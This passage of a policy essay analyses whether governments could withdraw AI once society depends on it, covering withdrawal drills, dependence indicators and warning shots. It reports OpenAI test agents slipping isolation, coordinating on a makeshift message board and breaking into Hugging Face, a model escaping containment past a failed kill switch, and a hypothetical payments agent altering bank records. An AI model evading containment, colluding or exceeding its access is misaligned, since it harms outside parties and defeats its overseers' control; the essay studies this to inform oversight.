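The Pentagon's experience suggests how much more work giving up AI altogether would create than switching models. Sankar said in the same interview that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it with AI in four hours. At 40 hours a week per person, that reduces 4,000 hours of work to four. The Pentagon kept this saving when it replaced Claude with ChatGPT. Without any AI, it would have had to find the other 3,996 hours or plan far fewer strikes. Sankar's company sells this software, so his figures may well be exaggerated, but even if they overstate the speedup tenfold,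 the work would take 100 times as long without AI.

Confusing the harm from switching supplier with the harm from doing without AI could lead to a bad decision. If switching does 1 unit of harm and doing without AI does 30, then by the first table of threshold credences a switch is justified at a 2% chance of disaster, but a general shutdown only at 60%. Someone who judged the harm of a general shutdown by the Pentagon's seven months might order one expecting mild inconvenience, then have to reverse it within days.

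Switching models may also remove less of the risk. It helps if the danger comes from something specific to one model, such as a flaw in its training, but not if every leading model has the same flaw.

Even switching could become difficult if everybody had to do it at once. The cases of Italy and the Pentagon involved only a single country and a single customer. If a government ordered OpenAI to stop serving ChatGPT everywhere, hundreds of millions of people would turn to a few competitors on the same day, and those competitors might not have enough chips to serve them.

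Of these cases, the Italian block comes closest to showing the effects of doing without AI. It lasted for weeks and covered a whole country, at a time when the alternatives were newer or did less than they do now. The outages came without warning but were too short to show much. The study by Pedersen and colleagues at three Norwegian colonoscopy clinics was in one respect a better test than either, because its last phase removed the AI without replacing it. But the doctors in it had never handed over much of their work. The dependence argument is about completely withdrawing AI from a function that people have stopped doing themselves, and no case yet meets both conditions.

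The cases count against the more pessimistic view that organizations can't give up any AI system once it is part of their work. The Pentagon had come to rely on a single model for its classified work, yet it got rid of that model within months, during a war and despite reported resistance from users. It could do so because the government was determined, gave itself time and could buy from rival companies. A government that wanted to shut down AI in general would have no rival AI to switch to.

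### What a proper test would look like

A test of withdrawal cost would need to separate the loss of a particular model from the loss of AI. Suppose a government has 30 benefits offices that each process 1,000 claims a week with the help of AI. It chooses at random which ten keep their usual model, which ten switch to another company's model and which ten work without any AI for twelve weeks. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

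| Claims processed per office | Week 1 | Week 4 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Different model | 900 | 980 | 1,000 |
| No AI | 450 | 600 | 700 |

The offices with a different model lose a little output at first and then none, so looking only at them would understate the effect of withdrawal. The offices without AI improve too, but after twelve weeks they still process 300 fewer claims a week than the others. If they processed an average of 600 claims a week over that period, each would have a backlog of 4,800 claims, nearly five weeks of normal work.

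The researchers would have to count mistakes as well as claims processed, since a clerk under pressure may approve everything. They would also need to keep clerks from using AI anyway, as people in Italy tried to do during the block there, because a clerk who pastes claims into a chatbot on their own phone makes the office look more capable without AI than it is. Someone would also have to search the office's other software for hidden AI, as the Pentagon's contractors had to search theirs for Claude.

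To tell whether the offices have lost any of their old ability, we would need to know how many claims they processed before they had AI. If they processed 800 a week then and 700 now, they have lost some. If they processed 700 both times, they have lost none, and the gap comes from a larger workload, like the radiologists' extra scans.

Withdrawing AI as a test would be hard to justify where delay kills people. A hospital could start with routine scans, keep the AI ready to switch back on, and end the test if waiting times passed a set limit. The results would then be least informative about urgent care, where the harm from withdrawal matters most. Organizations that already hold withdrawal drills could fill part of that gap by recording how their emergency teams perform.

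Even a well-run test would probably underestimate the disruption from a national shutdown. During a test, an office without AI could send its hardest claims to an office that still had it, or borrow a few experienced clerks. In a national shutdown, no office would have AI and all of them would be looking for the same clerks. The test would be more realistic if it withdrew AI from every office in a region at the same time, or if it took place after the offices had used AI for years, when some clerks would never have processed a claim without it.

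## Signs that withdrawal is becoming infeasible

A government needs to know whether it could cope with an AI shutdown before one happens. This requires indicators that would warn it while there is still time to rebuild fallbacks.

A useful indicator has to be measurable, change before withdrawal becomes infeasible, and track dependence rather than use. The number of scans a hospital's AI reads fails the last requirement, as the earlier comparison of two hospitals showed.

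Possible signs fall into four groups: how much people use AI, whether fallbacks still work, how many other suppliers an organization could move to, and how willing officials are to order a shutdown. Use is the easiest to measure but the least informative.

### How much people use AI

In its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. A year earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had more than 800 million. Someone who asks for a recipe on Sundays and a clerk who can't process a claim without ChatGPT each count as one weekly user. The count could even fall while dependence grew, if people stopped opening ChatGPT because their employers had built the same model into all their other software.

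Anthropic's figures come closer to measuring how much of a job AI has taken over. In an October 2026 securities filing, which Infobae reported, the company said that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September. Code per engineer had risen to more than 45 times its 2024 level.

If Anthropic lost Claude and its engineers returned to their 2024 pace, each would produce about 2% as much code as now. The company managed at that pace in 2024, so it might get by, though far more slowly. But its engineers might be unable to maintain all the code Claude has written since, and the company could then struggle to keep its existing products running. The 90% figure is consistent with both possibilities. Someone would have to watch a team of engineers work without Claude to tell which is true.

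Financial regulators mostly measure use too. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of firms were using AI and another 10% planned to within three years. The U.S. Census Bureau publishes figures every two weeks on whether businesses use AI, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, also suggests counting job advertisements for AI specialists. Counting advertisements for the jobs that AI has taken over would be more useful, because a bank that stopped hiring people to screen payments three years ago is probably losing its ability to screen them without AI.

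### Whether the fallbacks still work

The most direct way to measure a fallback is to time how long an organization takes to resume a function without AI. A manager's estimate is a poor substitute for this test, as the accounting firm discovered when it dropped its asset software.

But this measure may change too late. Suppose a bank needs six people who can screen payments without AI and has twelve. Two leave at the end of each year, and the bank doesn't replace them. After three years it still has six, and a test would find that it could resume screening within a day. After four years it has four, and if training takes two years, the bank would need two years to resume screening in full. To avoid this gap, it would have had to start training people by the end of the second year, when a test would still have found no problem.

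The number of staff who can still do the work without AI gives an earlier warning, because it starts falling in the first year. This number is hard to measure accurately, since personnel files may list people as qualified even if they haven't worked unaided for a decade.

A regulator could also track the share of critical functions for which staff have rehearsed a manual procedure. If a hospital had written procedures for 18 of its 20 critical functions but had practiced only six of them in the past year, it would score 30%. A high score would not rule out a serious gap, because the same hospital would score 95% if it had practiced procedures for every function except emergency imaging.

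Regulators don't appear to publish any of these three figures for AI. The nearest evidence comes from the colonoscopy studies in Poland and Norway, which measured how well individual doctors worked without AI, but not whether a whole hospital could operate without it. Park and colleagues suggest that monitoring people's skills could give warning as AI approaches the threshold in their model. That would require repeatedly testing people working without AI.

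### How many suppliers an organization could move to

The number of alternative suppliers matters most when a government wants to stop one company's models. The best figures again come from British finance. The Financial Stability Board reports that the three most common suppliers made up 44% of the AI model providers that firms named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. *BoE/FCA*, by the law firm CMS, gives the equivalent share for cloud computing as 73%.

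These are shares of the suppliers that firms named, so a company that screens all of a bank's payments may count the same as one that drafts its newsletters. Firms rated only about 16% of their third-party AI uses as highly material, which suggests that they could have lost most of them without serious harm. But firms made these ratings themselves, and the survey is now two years old. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that a new survey is due this year.

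A count of suppliers can also overstate how many independent options an organization has. A ministry might have four AI models to choose from, three of which run on the same cloud company's servers. If that company failed, the ministry would have one option left. A firm with too many suppliers may also find its systems hard to manage.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) comes closest of any law to requiring firms to be able to leave a supplier. Article 28 requires financial firms to have an exit strategy for any outside digital service that supports a critical or important function (Springlex, 2022). According to Orbiq, a company that publishes templates for these plans, a firm must identify alternatives and be able to leave without disrupting its business or harming its clients. Its plans must be documented, reviewed and "sufficiently tested". Firms must also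 assess how hard a supplier would be to replace and whether many others use it, according to *DORA*, an online summary of the rules.

It is less clear how well firms comply. Orbiq's *Free DORA Exit Strategy Template (2026)* claims that early inspections led by the European Central Bank repeatedly found generic, untested exit strategies. Orbiq has an interest in that finding, so the claim needs confirmation from the inspectors.

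Even a well-tested exit plan may not give a bank a fallback in an AI shutdown. A bank could presumably satisfy the law by showing that it can move its fraud screening from one AI model to another over a weekend. If the government then stopped every advanced model, the bank would lose its current model and the replacement at the same time. The law may also not cover models that a bank downloads and runs itself, because the bank has no contract to leave.

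The Financial Stability Board's suggested indicators also omit how long a bank would need to switch to working without AI services, though they include the cost and time of switching between services. The Board also found little evidence that authorities were examining in depth how replaceable AI services are. Among the authorities that answered its survey, fewer than half collected monitoring data every year, and none did so more often.

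Regulators could close much of this gap by requiring European banks to state, in the exit plans they already have to write, how long each function covered would take to resume if no AI were available. It is uncertain whether they will. In Britain, Breeden (2026) rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank of England was taking a "wait and see" approach, in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that American banking agencies have spent the year placing AI agents outside their guidance, while state attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite.

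### Whether officials are willing to order a stop

When officials exempt a service from a shutdown, they are judging that withdrawing it would do too much harm. In March 2026, for example, a Pentagon memo allowed exemptions from the department's order to remove Claude.

But exemptions are hard to interpret. An official may ask for one because the service has no fallback, or because the staff like the product. The Pentagon official who expected trouble replacing Claude overestimated how long it would take. An exemption can also make a wider stop more feasible. A government that lets hospitals keep their AI for six months may find it much easier to switch off everything else. Exemptions are worrying when officials keep renewing them while nobody builds a fallback.

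Requests for exemptions are also a late sign, because officials make them only after someone has ordered a shutdown. A government could get an earlier warning by asking every ministry each year which AI systems it would want to exempt from a hypothetical one-month shutdown, and what it would need before it could give them up. If the list grew from four systems to forty in three years, the government would have reason to investigate, even if some ministries were exaggerating.

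### A study of dependence in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025, for signs of disempowerment. The researchers define a conversation as disempowering if it makes people's beliefs less accurate, or leads them to value judgments or actions that don't fit their own values. They couldn't see what most people did afterward, so they mainly measured a conversation's potential to disempower. They also looked for four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely, including reliance on AI.

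Anthropic's summary of the study gives these rates for severe cases:

| What the researchers looked for | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Potential to distort value judgments | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 6,000 |
| User in a vulnerable state | 1 in 300 |
| Emotional attachment to the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance or dependency | 1 in 2,500 |
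| Treating the AI as an authority | 1 in 3,900 |

The researchers rated reliance as severe when users seemed unable to function without AI, for example if they asked it whether to shower or eat first. In roughly a quarter of the moderate and severe cases, other sources of support, such as friends, family or therapists, were absent or the user had rejected them. This is the closest the study comes to measuring fallbacks.

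One in 2,500 is a share of conversations. The share of people may be smaller, because someone who depends on Claude probably talks to it more than most users do. The ratings, which another Claude model assigned, are also rough. More than 95% of them fell within one level of a human rater's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A model that rated every conversation mild would be off by more than one level only on the severe ones.

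In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell why. The users who leave ratings may have changed, or people may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Users also gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that watched only customer satisfaction could miss the problem or make it worse.

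The study doesn't measure whether anyone could do without AI. A user who tells Claude "I can't get through my day without you" might manage without it after a difficult week, and someone who never mentions relying on it might be unable to cope. The study also covered only consumer accounts and filtered out purely technical conversations, such as routine coding help, so it would probably miss an engineering team that could no longer work without Claude.

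Under their definition, losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if people need that skill to understand the world or act on their values. Their example of a loss that doesn't count is someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. That is a sensible way to study personal autonomy, but a government considering switching off GPS would need to know how many sailors could still navigate by the stars.

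### A withdrawal drill for a payments system

An organization can use staff lists, exit plans and surveys to predict whether it could do without AI, but it only finds out for certain by trying. That is the main argument for withdrawal drills, in which an organization works without AI for a set time. Park and colleagues recommend such "fire drills" and argue that perfectly reliable AI would leave people most vulnerable, because they would never have to practice working without it. No hospital or payments system appears to have published the results of such a drill.

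Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day. Its AI screens them for fraud and settles all but 1,000 suspicious cases, which go to a team of 40 people. Without the AI, the bank would use older fixed-rule software, which would send the team 8,000 cases a day. Each person can check 100 a day, so the team would fall behind by 4,000 cases a day. The bank therefore plans to borrow 40 former screeners from other departments if the AI is shut down, and to handle wages, benefits and payments to hospitals first.

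The regulator tells the bank which week the five-day drill will start but not which day. That morning, the AI's decisions disappear from the team's screens. The AI keeps running out of sight, so that the bank can bring it back quickly if customers are at risk. The organizers time four things:

- how long it takes until AI no longer influences any payment, including AI hidden in other companies' software
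- how long the borrowed screeners take to arrive and start work
- how long it takes until urgent payments go out on the day they are due
- how long the team can keep this up

To check accuracy as well as speed, the organizers mix 200 simulated frauds in with the real payments. If the AI normally catches 180 and the team catches 150, the bank would miss about 30 more frauds in every 200 without the AI. People should choose the simulated frauds, since a misaligned AI could pick ones that make the team look better or worse than it is.

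The bank and the regulator agree in advance that the bank fails the test if any wages arrive more than a day late, if the team catches fewer than 140 of the fakes, or if a manager switches the AI back on early. It also fails if staff get through the week only by consulting another chatbot.

When an organization fails to work without AI, the reason matters as much as the failure itself. Sienicki and Sienicki write that people may lose the knowledge, the resources or the organizational capacity to work without it. If a bank's fraud screeners no longer recognize fraud, retraining them may take years, but if they sat idle all morning because nobody knew who could give them access to the system, the bank can fix the problem in a week.

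How often to repeat the drill depends on how fast abilities fade, and estimates vary widely. Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* assumes that institutions lose 8% of their capacity a year, but cites an estimate that people who rely on AI lose 10% to 15% of a skill every month. At 8% a year, an ability would take about eight years to halve, and an annual drill would give plenty of warning. At 10% a month, it would halve in less than seven months, before the next annual drill. A bank could start with quarterly drills and hold them less often if the results stayed steady.

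Drills would do little to keep people in practice. A five-day drill takes up about 2% of a working year, and in Park and colleagues' simulation, people lost most of their skill even when they did 20% of their tasks unaided. A bank that failed a drill would need to give its staff regular work without AI as well as run another drill.

### How much warning drills could give

Barnett holds that no reliable indicators precede a point of no return. This view is strongest for hidden chips and for the abilities of models that nobody has trained yet.

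A hospital can test its dependence on AI now by switching the AI off for a day and seeing what happens. If the time its staff needed to resume reading urgent scans rose from 10 minutes to 25 and then 45 over three annual drills, and its stroke patients could wait only an hour, its managers would know that the hospital might soon be unable to switch the AI off safely.

Drills still wouldn't reveal exactly when withdrawal becomes infeasible, because they measure the losses it would cause, not how much loss officials would accept. Ten banks might each pass a drill by borrowing the same 40 retired screeners, who couldn't work at all ten at once. A regulator could catch that by comparing the banks' plans, but would find it harder to foresee what would happen if hospitals, banks and power companies all lost AI in the same week.

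Barnett is probably right that governments won't see exactly when withdrawal becomes infeasible, but they could see themselves getting closer to that point. Barnett proposes requiring AI developers to report their models' capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks. If operators of essential services also had to report the results of their drills, a government would have evidence about the harm a shutdown would cause as well as the danger that might justify one.

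For now, governments have plenty of figures on use and almost none on fallbacks:

| Indicator | Latest reading | What would be alarming |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users of OpenAI's products | 1.2 billion (September 2026) | No number by itself |
| Claude's share of code written at Anthropic | Over 90% (September 2026) | Engineers can't repair a serious fault with Claude off |
| Severe reliance in consumer conversations with Claude | 1 in 2,500 (December 2025) | A steady rise among comparable users |
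| Tested time to resume a function without AI | None published | Longer than the people it serves can safely wait |
| Critical functions with a rehearsed manual procedure | None published | Any function that lives depend on lacks one |
| Staff still able to do the work | None published for whole organizations | Too few will remain by the time replacements finish training |
| Top three suppliers' share of AI model providers named by British financial firms | 44% (2024), up from 18% (2022) | Critical functions that no other supplier could take over |
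| Exemptions from orders to stop | Allowed by the Pentagon (March 2026) | Repeated renewals while nobody builds a fallback |

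## Whether a warning shot would lead to withdrawal

A government could learn from drills how much harm a shutdown would do, but it would still need a reason to order one. Many people expect an early accident to provide that reason. If the accident happened while hospitals and banks could still manage without AI, and governments acted on it, the fourth premise of the dependence argument would be false, because convincing evidence would have arrived before withdrawal became too harmful.

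To make anyone withdraw an AI system, a warning shot like this has to meet four conditions:

1. People with the power to act notice it.
2. They blame AI for it, and not just a careless employee or a foreign government.
3. They think something similar or worse is likely to happen again.
4. They decide that preventing it is worth the withdrawal cost.

If an incident that has met the earlier conditions always has a 70% chance of meeting the next one, only about one incident in four would lead to a withdrawal. Officials' estimate of the probability of disaster rises when an incident is noticed, when it is blamed on AI and when it seems likely to recur. But even an incident that frightens everybody gives officials no reason to order a stop if their estimate stays below the threshold credence.

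### Why a warning might not be enough

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, expects weaker AI systems to provide some warning, because they are worse at judging what they can get away with. But he thinks it too optimistic to rely on this. People may recognize a problem without solving it. For example, a company that penalizes a model for the lies it catches may only teach the model to lie without being caught. More capable systems will also be better at predicting what people will catch, so visible misbehavior may become rarer even if the problem remains. And some companies and governments may carry on even when the danger is common knowledge, which puts pressure on careful ones to do the same.

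Carlsmith compares this to climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem is still getting worse. A sudden disaster may not prompt much more action. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out that COVID-19 caused 15 to 35 million extra deaths, and that societies have since done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic.

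Carlsmith also sees reason for hope, since a frightening failure could lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements or even bans that would have seemed out of the question before. Societies do sometimes give up a useful technology. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use much less nuclear power, and people have largely avoided cloning humans. But countries that turned away from nuclear power still had coal and gas, and nobody had come to rely on human cloning, so these examples are weak evidence of whether a society would give up a technology that has no fallback.

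In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, the essayist Gwern (2024) doubts that people would recognize a warning shot, calling it "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened its users. It couldn't carry out the threats, so people found them funny, and Microsoft patched the behavior. Gwern compares this to a small child who threatens to kill someone. Adults laugh because they know that children almost always grow up to be decent people, but nobody knows that AI will turn out well.

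Gwern argues that nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, by definition, so anyone who wants to dismiss it can cite the lack of harm. Engineers call this habit normalization of deviance. Workers break a safety rule, nothing goes wrong, and they conclude that the rule was too strict. Investigators find the ignored warnings only after a disaster, such as a plant explosion. People can resist the habit, but it takes deliberate effort. Aviation authorities, for example, collect reports of near misses to learn from them.

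Good safety work can also make warnings scarcer. As Christiano observed in the 2019 essay, people who are good at catching small failures may never see a medium-sized one. Suppose that, without monitoring, AI would cause ten medium-sized accidents and then a catastrophe. If monitoring has a 90% chance of preventing each accident but can't prevent the catastrophe, there is about a 35% chance that none of the accidents happens and the catastrophe comes without serious warning. Companies can reduce this problem by publishing the failures they catch, if people pay attention to failures that did no harm.

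### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. These models had fewer safeguards than the versions it gives customers. OpenAI had tried to keep the AI agents off the internet and mostly apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions. Many were working on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. They looked for answers elsewhere and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which investigated independently, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

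OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the break-in to a research model that the company never intended to release. Agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some private test data into a public dataset. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026), only the more capable of the two models was unreleased, so Sol had already been released.

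An OpenAI team had noticed some of the forbidden messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who later handled the problem didn't realize what this activity meant. The company's monitoring raised the alarm on July 19, about a week after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21 and later called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It reported no effect on its customers' data or the availability of its products.

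### What followed

OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then restored this work in stages. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI had recently paused its own staff's access to another model, built for long tasks, after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI later restored access.

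On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, and it slowed work on the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Its largest planned run remained on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

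The break-in was only one reason for that pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives Astra as a separate reason, and the company's safety rules already committed it to pausing if a model reached the critical level. By September 11, OpenAI had launched the model as GPT-6 Astra. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that demand then strained the company's computers so much that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan that month.

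On September 20, another research model gained limited access to the internet during training. According to 吴's *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and people stepped in three minutes later, but they ended the training job only after two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. ChatGPT and the API kept running, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

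In November, OpenAI described Control Room, its 35-second halt system, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The 35 seconds isn't directly comparable to the two and a half hours, which may include time people spent working out what to do, and a faster switch doesn't help people decide whether to use it.

Meta also disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system, and Anthropic found three cases in which its models had reached real systems during tests. Anthropic said in August that its safeguards made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). However, it froze part of its training and moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work.

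The federal government did less. President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports. By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

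- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Congress has passed none of them.

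On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). Four days later, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*).

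On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at both companies no longer believed anyone could safely release the companies' strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

As of early December, the break-in and the incidents that followed it do not appear to have led any company or government to withdraw a service that the public relied on.

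### How far the break-in met the four conditions

The public noticed quickly. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) used the term the day after OpenAI's announcement. Earlier warnings inside the company had achieved much less. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told top executives the company wasn't properly monitoring its models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time. This fits Gwern's argument, because the concern spread only after the agents had attacked another company.

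People disagreed more about what was to blame. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* blames poor management. OpenAI's explanation includes both misaligned models and missing safeguards. OpenAI was already monitoring much of its other work but not these tests, and it estimates that its improved system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Someone who mainly blames missing monitoring will want more monitoring and has little reason to want the models withdrawn.

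The incident seemed likely to recur, since similar ones followed within weeks and OpenAI said it expected to pause again. That counts against the fear that people would dismiss every warning. It doesn't settle Carlsmith's worry that more capable systems might cause fewer visible incidents because they hide their behavior better.

OpenAI also judged the danger serious enough to accept long delays to its research and to add monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. In this case, convincing evidence about training at one company arrived while the company could still tolerate a pause, but nobody had to make the same judgment about a service that hospitals or banks need.

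A warning shot can increase dependence on AI. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* cautions that people may respond to an AI attack by wanting more AI for defense. This began within a week of OpenAI's announcement, when dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to build open AI tools for cybersecurity (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon. A hospital that relied on AI to keep out AI hackers couldn't safely switch it off while attackers still used theirs, so the warning would have made withdrawal more dangerous.

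### Why public services kept running

One explanation is that OpenAI kept its deployed models running because people depended on them. It could pause training with little effect on anyone outside the company, but withdrawing ChatGPT would have disrupted the lives of hundreds of millions of people.

The other explanation is that OpenAI stopped the right things. The danger came mainly from an unreleased model under weakened safeguards. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, it found that attempts to break into computer systems could be more than 100 times rarer. In that case, withdrawing ChatGPT would have disrupted people's lives and removed little of the risk.

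The evidence slightly favors the second explanation. OpenAI kept Sol on sale after it had taken part in the attack, and released Astra about a month after saying that it might have critical hacking abilities, but a company might do both to earn money or keep up with rivals, even if every customer could manage without its products. In June, a month before the break-in, government action had led Anthropic to withdraw two models that people were already using, so a product's popularity didn't rule out withdrawing it.

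Both explanations predict that OpenAI would not withdraw Sol, so the lack of a withdrawal isn't evidence for one over the other. Records of what OpenAI's executives discussed in July and August would help, and California's lawsuit may make some of them public. If the executives considered withdrawing Sol and decided that too many businesses would fail without it, dependence was protecting the product. The narrower response was justified if they found no significant danger in the version that customers use.

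Independent researchers could also check how safe that version is. Suppose agents in the original tests attacked outside systems in one run out of 100. After a hundredfold improvement, they would still do so in one run out of 10,000, or 100 times a day if customers ran a million such tasks daily. The real number could be far lower, since few customers ask for anything like OpenAI's hacking tests.

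The best evidence would be the same fault appearing in two of a company's public products, one that customers could easily replace and one they couldn't. If the company withdrew the first within hours but kept the second running for months, dependence would be the likely reason.

### If the same failure happened in a payments system

Imagine that in 2031 one company's AI agents settle payments for most of a country's banks. Before a holiday, managers tell the agents to clear a backlog by midnight. Some payments can't go through because two banks' records disagree, so the agents break into the banks' systems and change the records to match. For three days, many people don't receive their wages.

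Everyone would notice. People who can't buy food don't need a technical report to tell them that something is wrong.

They might not agree that AI was to blame. The supplier could say that a bank had given the agents too much access, the bank could blame the supplier, and newspapers could suspect foreign hackers. When a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, it was unclear whether AI had played any part. Investigating would be even harder if the agents also kept the records of the incident.

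The supplier would probably announce a fix within days. Officials would want to believe it worked, but they would have reason to doubt it. In July 2026, OpenAI rebuilt the internal service that its agents had misused, and the agents found another way onto the internet the same day.

Finally, officials would have to decide whether stopping the agents was worth the disruption. The table uses invented numbers to compare three versions of the country. Officials fear that the same model might cause a much worse disaster, with a loss of 100, and stopping the agents would halve that risk.

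| Share of payments the AI handles | People paid late | Officials' estimate of the chance of disaster | Expected loss a stop would prevent | Withdrawal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 6% | 3 | 1 |
| 40% | 400,000 | 20% | 10 | 8 |
| 90% | 900,000 | 30% | 15 | 40 |

Officials have reason to stop the agents in the first two cases but not in the third, even though the third failure hurts the most people and frightens officials the most. Wider use makes a failure harder to ignore, but it also leaves fewer fallbacks. With 90% of payments at stake, officials would need to put the chance of disaster above 80% to justify stopping the agents. They might still choose something less drastic, such as going back to an older model.

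People would also learn from the three days of chaos what life without the system is like. In 2021, Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, shut down its pipeline after criminals attacked its billing systems. The attack never reached the pipeline's controls, so the fuel shortages and panic buying came from the shutdown. After a failure like that, many people would want the service back quickly. But if bank staff had kept urgent payments moving by hand, officials might learn that they could manage without the agents.

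Officials deciding whether to withdraw an AI system from hospitals would have to weigh the deaths withdrawal would cause against those it might prevent. Suppose a system that orders drugs for 100 hospitals makes an error that kills six patients. Switching it off would delay treatment and kill about 40 people in the first month, while leaving it on would carry a 10% chance of a failure that kills 1,000. The expected loss from leaving it on is 100 lives, so a health minister who believed these figures should switch it off. But about 40 people would then die, and nobody could prove that the larger failure would have happened.

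## Halting part of AI while the rest keeps running

Dependence is a much bigger obstacle to halting inference, the running of existing models, than to halting training. The health minister's choice is hard because patients already rely on the system that orders their drugs. If a government only stopped companies from training new models, that system would keep running. Patients, banks and offices would notice no change that day, because nobody relies on a model that doesn't exist yet.

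### A cap on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for such a halt. The United States and China would lead, other countries would join, and the halt could last for decades. *The Closing Window* takes its model of restraint from this draft, which Barnett co-wrote.

The treaty bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. Runs that use more than 10²² need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Existing models could stay in service, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

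The cap is low enough that 50 to 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about three times as many operations as the cap allows. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure partly because training methods improve, so a model trained within the cap in 2030 could be far more capable than one trained within it today. For the same reason, the treaty restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

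Countries would have 120 days to gather their AI chips into monitored data centers. The rule would cover any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years to reach the cap. Companies would keep their large data centers, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into one and use them remotely.

Inspectors would need to tell whether chips are training a model or running one. One approach is to connect the chips with slow cables. With 2025 methods, chips have to exchange data much faster to train a model than to run one, so slow cables would let services continue but prevent large-scale training.

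The draft is harsher when monitoring fails. If inspectors can't be sure what a group of chips is doing, the owner has to switch them off. A country that agreed only to stop training could then lose services it depends on because somebody found a way to fool the monitors.

### Who would bear the cost

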